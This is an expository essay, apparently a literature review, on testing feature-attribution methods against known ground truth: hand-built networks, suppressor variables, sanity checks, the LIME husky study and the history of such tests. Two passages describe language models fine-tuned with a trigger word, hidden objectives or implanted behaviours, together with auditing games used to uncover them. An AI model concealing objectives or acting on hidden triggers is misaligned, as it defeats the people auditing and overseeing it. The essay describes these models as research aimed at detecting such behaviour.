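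$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. The full network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

An image with three orange pixels, two blue pixels and one background pixel has counts of 3 and 2, so the probability of "orange" is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73.1 percent. Replacing an orange pixel with background lowers it to 50 percent, while replacing a blue one raises it to 88.1 percent. The background pixel adds to neither count. A correct attribution for "orange" is therefore positive on the orange pixels, negative on the blue ones and zero on the background, which can be determined without measuring accuracy.

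Zhang and colleagues score a map by the share of its attribution on the right pixels (precision) and by how fully it covers them (recall). They combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. Pixels that match the baseline score zero, but the grey background differs slightly from black and can pick up attribution when black is the baseline. LIME scores whole segments of an image, and its result depended on the software that cut the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values in neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

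Zhang and colleagues intend the test only to expose bad methods, which is wise because passing can be easy. A map that gives every pixel the top score has a recall of 1, and its precision is the fraction $c$ of the image that the patches cover. Its F1 score is $2c/(1+c)$, which reaches 0.5 when the patches fill a third of the image. Failures also call for some caution, because the detector outputs 0 at 126, 1 at 127 and 0 again at 128, and few trained networks would treat neighbouring shades so differently.

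The hand-built network can also be used to check deletion tests directly, since the correct ranking of the attribution methods is known. In one version, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the design and disturb the counts, much as unfamiliar input disturbs a trained network. The deletion test's rank correlation with the correct ranking was 0.61 without this disturbance and 0.47 with it. For the insertion test, which adds pixels back in order of their scores, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. Distribution shift therefore made both tests less accurate, but their rankings agreed only moderately with the correct one even without it.

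### Unit tests

Software engineers test a program's smallest parts separately, in what they call unit tests. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, do the same for attribution with small hand-built networks that each show one kind of behaviour. For most of them, the correct score of a feature is the change in output when the feature is set to zero:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

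The table gives each method's mean squared error on four of the networks, so lower is better:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
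| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

In the conflict network, a switch cancels another feature. Lee and colleagues compare this to a fever-reducing drug, which makes a patient's normal temperature much less reassuring. A minimal version is

$$f(x, c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1000c)$$

With $x = 3$, the output is 6 when the switch $c$ is 0, and 0 when it is 1. Suppose the switch is on. XAI-Units removes the switch first, which raises the output from 0 to 6, so the switch gets −6. Removing $x$ then lowers the output to 0 again, so $x$ gets 6. Removing them in the other order changes nothing at either step. The candidates for the right answer are therefore:

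| Rule | Score of $x$ | Score of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $c$ first (XAI-Units) | 6 | −6 |
| Remove $x$ first | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 3 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives zeros because the ReLU stays off from the baseline (0, 0) to the input. By the XAI-Units rule, its squared error on each feature is 36 and the Shapley value's is 9, which is consistent with Integrated Gradients having the larger error in the benchmark. If Lee and colleagues had removed $x$ first, Integrated Gradients would have had zero error. The right answer therefore depends on a convention about which feature to remove first, even though every weight in the network is known.

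XAI-Units reverses the order for the interaction network, where the switch changes the other feature's weight, for example from 1 to 3. With $x = 2$ and the switch on, the output is 6. Removing $x$ first takes the output to zero, so $x$ gets all 6 and the switch gets nothing, although turning it off would have cut the output to 2. The Shapley value gives 4 to $x$ and 2 to the switch, which seems at least as reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Lee and colleagues illustrate the interaction with a credit score in which salary counts differently for old and young clients. Under the benchmark's rule, age would get an attribution of zero.

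The last column has a different fault. The network's output depends on a feature being zero, as a medical model's output might depend on a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues say that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score, but by their formula the correct score is zero, because replacing 0 with 0 changes nothing. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero must also give the feature a score of zero, so its error is 0.000, even though this unit was meant to catch that behaviour.

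KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between their results on the conflict network must come from the estimation. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the linear model that KernelSHAP fits, but that fit would return the exact Shapley values if it included every combination of features, so a more likely cause is too few samples.

XAI-Units is most convincing as a way of finding bugs. One of its classifiers has features that add the same amount to every class score and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline, should give these features zero attribution. However, the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place, and correcting this brought the error to zero.

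The package also includes a test for generated text, which uses a trained model rather than a hand-built one. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On a measure of how much attribution fell on that word, deleting words one at a time scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. The perfect score is unsurprising, since deleting the word is also how one would check that the model relies on it. This model's score on school mathematics problems had fallen from about 50 to 8 percent. A second model, which kept its general abilities, also responded to the word, but no method scored above 0.08 on it.

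### Testing the tests with simple shapes

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* controls the data, but the networks learn their weights through training. Its *Where's Waldo?* pages contain circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, in varying colours, sizes, angles and positions. The trained networks identified about 99 percent of the shapes correctly. Any attribution on the background counts as a mistake.

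The researchers mainly used the dataset to judge measures of attribution quality that need no ground truth. They compared maps from ten attribution methods on four networks with the outline of the shape, then checked which measures agreed with that comparison. Average Drop, a common measure, agreed least. It dims the parts of an image that a map does not highlight and records how much the network's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. The paper's own measure, ARCC, agreed most. It uses ROAD, the deletion test with blended filler, and also favors small maps and maps that stay similar when the method runs again on the highlighted part alone.

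ARCC's lead may be partly due to the dataset. Many of the shapes are small, so a measure that gives small maps higher scores will tend to agree with their outlines. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies, because a network could tell a square from a triangle by its corners, and a faithful map would then leave most of the square dark.

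### Noise that a model subtracts

The right answer is harder to settle for suppressor variables. In the earlier example, $x_1$ is signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$. It is unclear whether a good attribution should highlight $x_2$.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues drew attention to the problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates. A model may put a large weight on a sensor that records only interference, because it can use that sensor to subtract the interference from the other sensors' readings. A surgeon who took the weight as a sign of brain activity could remove the wrong tissue.

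Wilming and colleagues turned this into a rule: a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so $x_2$ should get no attribution. They tested the rule on 8-by-8-pixel images, with label information only in the left half and a shared disturbance in the two upper corners. Linear models used the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left. LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, among others, highlighted the upper right corner. Some methods gave it more attribution than the lower left, where the signal was free of the disturbance.

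AttributionLab and XAI-Units both imply the opposite answer, because they define the correct attribution by a feature's effect on the output. Suppose the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, so $x_1 = 7$, $x_2 = 5$ and the output is 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output to 7, so the XAI-Units formula gives $x_2$ a score of −5. The axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues also requires a non-zero score, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the rule of Wilming and colleagues.

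The disagreement is over what "changing $x_2$" means. If someone edits the data file and raises $x_2$ from 5 to 6, the output falls from 2 to 1. If the noise itself rises to 6 in the real world, $x_1$ rises to 8 and the output stays at 2. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, are right that the edited input would never occur in the real world. But they also argue that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. That goes too far, since the model plainly takes $x_2$ as an input and would do worse without it.

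In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-feature problem and found that most of the popular methods they studied credit the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation among these methods. Deletion tests will not reveal the problem, because deleting a suppressor lowers the model's accuracy. Even retraining may not reveal it. If the signal and the noise are equally strong and the label is the sign of the signal, a model with both features is always right, while a new model with only $x_1$ is right 75 percent of the time. ROAR would therefore credit $x_2$ too. In the toy data used to validate ROAR, suppressors were so plentiful that removing most of them made little difference.

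Wilming and colleagues got the best results from methods based on covariance. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. If the signal has a variance of 1, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends the idea to non-linear models.

However, Pattern cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from an exact copy it doesn't use, which is the case that matters most for planted signals. Both have the same covariance with the model's output, so they get the same score. A hospital could not use Pattern to find out which of two equally informative marks its model uses. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that measures of influence may be useful for debugging, and suggest keeping only features that are both influential and associated with the label. This excludes both the suppressor and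 the unused copy, provided that the measure of influence is reliable.

### Edge filters and tetrominoes

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the suppressor problem to non-linear models. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In most tasks, the label is the type of shape, T or L. The shapes may stay in fixed places or move and rotate. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel outside the shape carries information about the noise inside it and acts as a suppressor.

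They compared 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model with four controls that never use the model, which were the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random scores and the image itself. Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as expected if suppressors attract attribution. In some settings, the controls matched or beat various attribution methods. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods in the task where the shapes moved and in the one where the label depended on a combination of two shapes.

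An edge filter has an unusual advantage here, since a smooth background contains few sharp edges apart from those of the shape. Clark and colleagues also advise caution about the moving shapes, which they had to make very conspicuous before the models could learn the task. The result still reflects poorly on the attribution methods, which, unlike the filter, could use the model as well as the image. It does not show that the filter would do better than them on ordinary photographs, which have edges throughout.

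The task with two shapes also exposes a weakness in the rule about association. Each shape is either lighter or darker than the background, and the label indicates whether the two match. Any pixel in either shape is lighter than the background half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Applied pixel by pixel, the rule would exclude both shapes, although together they determine the label. Clark and colleagues built the label from the shapes, so they sensibly count both as important, but this departs from the rule as Wilming and colleagues wrote it.

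Wilming and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice. In their 2026 watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues trained some networks with a watermark on half the images of each class. These networks could benefit from learning to subtract the watermark. If suppression were the main cause of high attributions, the watermark should have received more attribution in these networks than in networks trained without it. It received less, so suppression was probably not the main cause.

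### Whether "importance" is the wrong word

One possible defense of attribution methods is that each correctly computes a different mathematical quantity. In the conflict network, the gradient at the input is zero, and 3 and −3 are the average contributions over the two orders. On this view, the mistake is to call all of these numbers "importance".

The defence is right about the mathematics and explains why sound methods disagree, but it also means that almost no test could show a method to be wrong. Haufe and colleagues call this circular, because the method defines the problem it solves. The only possible error would then be a bug, such as the misplaced normalisation in DeepLIFT. Accepting the defence would also leave users with numbers that measure something few of them have asked about.

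Developers and researchers promote these methods for practical uses as well as for their formulas. Haufe and colleagues cite the paper that introduced LIME, in which the method highlights a flu patient's symptoms so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Other papers propose using attribution to discover unknown causes of disease or to tell a rejected borrower what to change. If a method is promoted for finding what a model relies on, it is fair to test whether it does so.

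Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state the question before designing a method to answer it, since different users need different answers. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model favours one sex or is correcting another feature for a difference between the sexes. A developer who wants to drop unused columns needs only a list of the features the model uses.

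They go further and argue that association with the label is necessary for every common purpose of attribution, including diagnosing faults in a model. The subtraction model is a counterexample. If the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and reports 0, the output rises from 2 to 7, and an engineer would want to know beforehand that the model depends on $x_2$.

The dispute has little bearing on the failures with hospital tags and watermarks. A tag that predicts the label and affects the model's output is important by either definition, so a method that misses it is wrong.

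## Why these tests came late

Researchers built most of these tests years after the methods they check had come into use. The main dates are:

| Year | Methods | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Gradient explanations of single predictions | |
| 2013 | Gradient saliency maps for image networks | |
| 2014 | Guided Backprop | |
| 2015 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Deletion tests |
| 2016 | LIME | Planted features, in the LIME paper itself |
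| 2017 | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, TCAV | Captions on photographs |
| 2018 | | ROAR, parameter randomisation |

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a prediction by the gradient of the predicted probability. Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to deep image networks four years later. Deletion tests followed within two years, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler check almost five years after the first image saliency maps.

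### The parameter-randomisation check

The check replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the saliency maps from before and after. If the method is sound, its map should change. Adebayo and colleagues randomised an ImageNet classifier block by block, starting at the output, and measured how much each method's maps differed from the originals.

Randomizing parts of the network changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but no amount of randomization changed those from Guided Backprop or Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

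With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network had become random, but the signed scores almost immediately lost all correlation with the original scores. Multiplying by the input helps explain why the outline remained. If six pixels have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, gradient times input gives the four black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the same two pixels stand out in every map. Someone looking only at brightness would miss a change in the sign of their scores.

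Passing this check proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing it is more serious, but whether a method fails depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The method therefore does not completely ignore the weights, and the 2018 description of some methods as "independent" of the model was too strong. But a method whose maps of ordinary photographs look the same with and without training is still a poor choice for explaining predictions on them.

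### The husky and the wolf

The best-known planted signal from before 2017 is in the paper that introduced LIME. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of an ImageNet network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

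The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky in the snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had identified the snow or background as a possible cue.

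| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is decent evidence that a LIME picture can help people who are already wondering what a classifier uses, but weak evidence that LIME is faithful. The students did not see maps from a rival method, randomly chosen patches, or a classifier that ignored the snow. Snow surrounds the animal in a snowy photograph, so random patches would often have landed on it too. Some of the change may also have come from looking at the same ten pictures twice, with a question in between about what the classifier was using. Before they saw any explanation, 17 of the 27 students already distrusted the classifier.

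The same paper contains two better tests, both on product reviews. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should contain. LIME recovered over 90 percent of those words on average. They compared LIME with random choice, with a greedy procedure that deletes one word at a time, and with the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues, which recovered far fewer.

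The other test added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each feature occurred in 20 percent of the examples of one class and 10 percent of the other. In the test data, it occurred in 10 percent of both. A model could therefore learn that such a feature made one class twice as likely, which would be useless on the test data. The test used pairs of random forests (collections of decision trees) that were equally accurate in validation but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. A simulated user had to pick the better forest from explanations of the validation examples, distrusting any prediction that depended on the artificial features it had seen.

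LIME did best here as well. The gradient method did only slightly better than random, which the paper mentions in a single sentence to explain why a graph omits it. So a planted test had shown a gradient-based method to be close to chance two years before ROAR did. The finding does not transfer directly to saliency maps, because this version of the method takes the gradient of a smooth approximation to the classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the approximation caused the poor result. Even so, 2016 is a fairer date than 2017 for the first planted tests of these methods.

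### Earlier tests on simulated data

Researchers in other fields had been testing importance scores against known answers for more than a decade by then. In 2003, the conference now called NeurIPS hosted a competition in feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. According to *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, the organisers added decoy columns, or "probes", with distributions similar to those of the real features, which let them rank algorithms by how well they filtered out irrelevant features. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues (2004) counted 78 research groups and 1,863 entries over 13 weeks in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*.

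One of the five datasets, MADELON, was artificial. According to DataHub, its data points form clusters at the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label. Five columns give a point's position, 15 more are weighted sums of those five, and the rest are probes with no predictive power. This design handles redundancy sensibly, since all 20 related columns count as informative and only selecting a probe is definitely a mistake. But the probes were secondary in the competition, where the main criterion was classification error. *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies* describes how one group, which came third, concentrated on that error throughout.

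Ecologists had the same problem with neural networks before image researchers did, and also called them black boxes. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, used simulated data to compare several ways of scoring a network's inputs. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) proposed another score, computed by randomising each input in turn, and tested it on simulated data in which every relationship was known.

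The closest precedent for the later failures comes from genetics, where researchers were using random forests to pick out relevant genes. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated datasets of 120 cases with five columns, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the null case, the label was a coin flip unrelated to any column, so a sound measure should have given all five similar scores.

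They repeated this 1,000 times with the standard software, and two of its three importance measures systematically favoured columns with many categories. The number of ways to divide $k$ categories into two groups suggests why:

$$2^{k-1} - 1$$

A tree can divide two categories into two groups in one way, and 20 categories in 524,287 ways. A tree that searches more divisions is more likely to find one that fits the coin flips by luck. The third measure, which shuffles a column and records the loss of accuracy, was close to zero on average for every column, as it should be. But it varied most for the column with 20 categories, so that column could look important in any single dataset. Strobl and colleagues also ran a version in which the two-category column did predict the label, and they recommended different software that passed both tests.

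The null case served much the same purpose as the random weights in the 2018 check. There is nothing to find, so anything the method finds is an artefact. The null case was published almost three years before the first entry in the timeline.

### Why the practice did not carry over

Some of the people who developed attribution knew the older work and thought their problem was different. Baehrens and colleagues cite a review of feature selection and object to its "ensemble view", which produces one list of useful columns for a whole dataset. They wanted to know what mattered in each case. Their example is a class of points that fills a right-angled triangle. The two coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, but only one matters near each of the shorter sides, while both matter along the hypotenuse. Samek and colleagues drew the same distinction when they introduced their deletion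 test in 2015.

The distinction is correct, but it doesn't rule out simulation. The triangle is an artificial dataset, and its geometry determines the correct direction at every point. Baehrens and colleagues drew their explanations on it as arrows and discussed how the arrows looked. They could have measured how far each arrow was from the correct direction and compared the result with another method's.

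Two practical differences may have mattered more, though this is a guess. A decoy column is easy to add to a table because a column such as blood pressure means the same thing in every row. A pixel may show an animal's nose in one photograph and sky in the next, so a planted feature for photographs has to be an object or a mark. The goal also differs. Feature selection is meant to find columns related to the label, and anyone who generated the data knows which those are. Attribution is about a trained model, which may not use a feature that its designers meant it to use, so experimenters also have to measure how much the model relies on that feature.

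### Missing ground truth, and axioms in its place

The first difficulty Hooker and colleagues mention is that "there is no ground truth," and they are right about networks trained on ordinary photographs. But their paper also contains a dataset of 16 features with a known correct ranking, which they used to check ROAR but not to test the attribution methods. The lack of ground truth in real data explains why nobody could simply mark saliency maps right or wrong, but not why so few people made artificial data for the purpose when ecologists and statisticians were doing so.

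Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms instead of tests because every test they could think of was ambiguous. The tests they discuss are deleting pixels and comparing attribution maps with boxes drawn around objects. A planted signal would have removed much of the ambiguity, because experimenters can separately measure how much the model relies on the signal and then compute attributions for images like those it trained on.

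The theorems may also have made the matter seem more settled than it was. Integrated Gradients is one of a family of methods that accumulate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. For the function $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), three paths give:

| Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 |
| Change $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 |
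| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 1 in every row, and every path satisfies the basic axioms. If two inputs with identical roles and values must also get identical scores, only the straight-line path qualifies, which gives Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that proofs like this, including newer ones that start from different axioms, fix the class of permitted methods in advance. None of them shows that an attribution map would lead a radiologist to the timestamp on an X-ray.

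Axioms came to prominence in 2017, the year of the caption experiment, so they cannot explain the shortage of tests before then. They look more like a result of the shortage, which they then made easier to accept. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), published three years after ROAR, still gives the difficulty of empirical evaluation as the reason for relying on axioms.

### Judging by eye

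The evidence is strongest for researchers' habit of judging attribution maps by how they look. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58 percent included a quantitative evaluation and 22 percent included a user study.

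The 58 percent is only partly reassuring, because many of those evaluations measured plausibility. The review covers 361 papers in all, including 49 that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing one. It lists 62 that compared explanations with what people would expect from their knowledge of the subject, and only 18 that used artificial data designed to have a known right answer. These counts are incomplete because Nauta and colleagues searched for titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpret". The Integrated Gradients paper appeared at one of the 12 conferences, but its title contains neither word.

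This habit is easy to fall into with image maps. Simonyan and colleagues presented theirs as pictures, and the number they reported measured how well the maps located objects. Boxes derived from the maps were wrong for 46.4 percent of the images in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had learned from human-drawn boxes. That is impressive for a network trained without boxes, but a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would have scored badly. An ecologist with a column of importance scores has no picture to judge and has to check the scores some other way. Adebayo and colleagues showed how little a good picture proves by comparing several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which closely resembled them.

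The small size of the field probably also delayed these tests, since it may have taken time for enough people to become interested. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015 across all 12 conferences, although early researchers often used other terms, such as "visualising". Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate attribution maps objectively. The number of papers grew steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018, the year of ROAR and the randomisation check.

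### Cost

One reason ROAR came late is the computation required for its thousands of training runs. Hooker and colleagues chose ResNet-50 partly because by then it could be trained well in a reasonable time. But researchers could have tried the idea years earlier without ImageNet, by deleting pixels from handwritten digits and retraining a small network. Feature selection already had a similar procedure, recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the least useful columns and retrains the model. Hooker and colleagues distinguish it from ROAR because it was used to choose features.

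The other tests needed little data or computation, so those demands don't explain why they came late. The husky classifier needed 20 photographs, and the caption experiment needed four networks. Parameter randomisation needs no training beyond the original network, so it could have been done as soon as the first saliency map appeared.

### Who ran the tests

Inventors of a method have little reason to look for its failures, and the early record fits this. The group behind layer-wise relevance propagation introduced the deletion test in 2015, and its own method did best. LIME did best in the LIME paper's tests, and TCAV beat saliency maps in the TCAV paper's caption experiment. ROAR and the randomisation check were the main contributions of their papers, and both produced poor results for popular methods. Nauta and colleagues found that papers which apply or evaluate explanation methods without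 introducing one became much more common in 2019 and again in 2020.

The claim that incentives caused the delay is still conjecture. None of these researchers describes avoiding a test, and a new method may win because it is better. Been Kim is also a clear counterexample, having co-invented SmoothGrad and then co-authored ROAR, in which SmoothGrad often did worse than a single gradient map. Kim also worked on the caption experiment, the randomisation check and BAM. Because so much of the early testing was linked to one researcher, chance may explain much of its timing.

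### Language models with hidden objectives

Researchers began running planted tests on newer interpretability tools sooner. Sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can often name, became popular in 2023. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked auditors to discover it, with sparse autoencoders among the available tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes such auditing games as a prominent way to evaluate interpretability tools. Experimenters fine-tune a model to have a behaviour that it conceals, then measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it. The paper's experiments adapt the idea by comparing an AI agent that has the tool with one that does not, a control that the husky experiment lacked.

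In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 language models with implanted behaviours (*AuditBench*) and built an AI agent to investigate them. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent did best with tools that need no access to the model's internals, especially ones that use other models to write varied prompts. Tools that use the internals sometimes helped too.

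How experimenters plant the behaviour affects the result, as it does with watermarks and blurs. Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours easier to uncover when the model had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours will also help find those that arise naturally.
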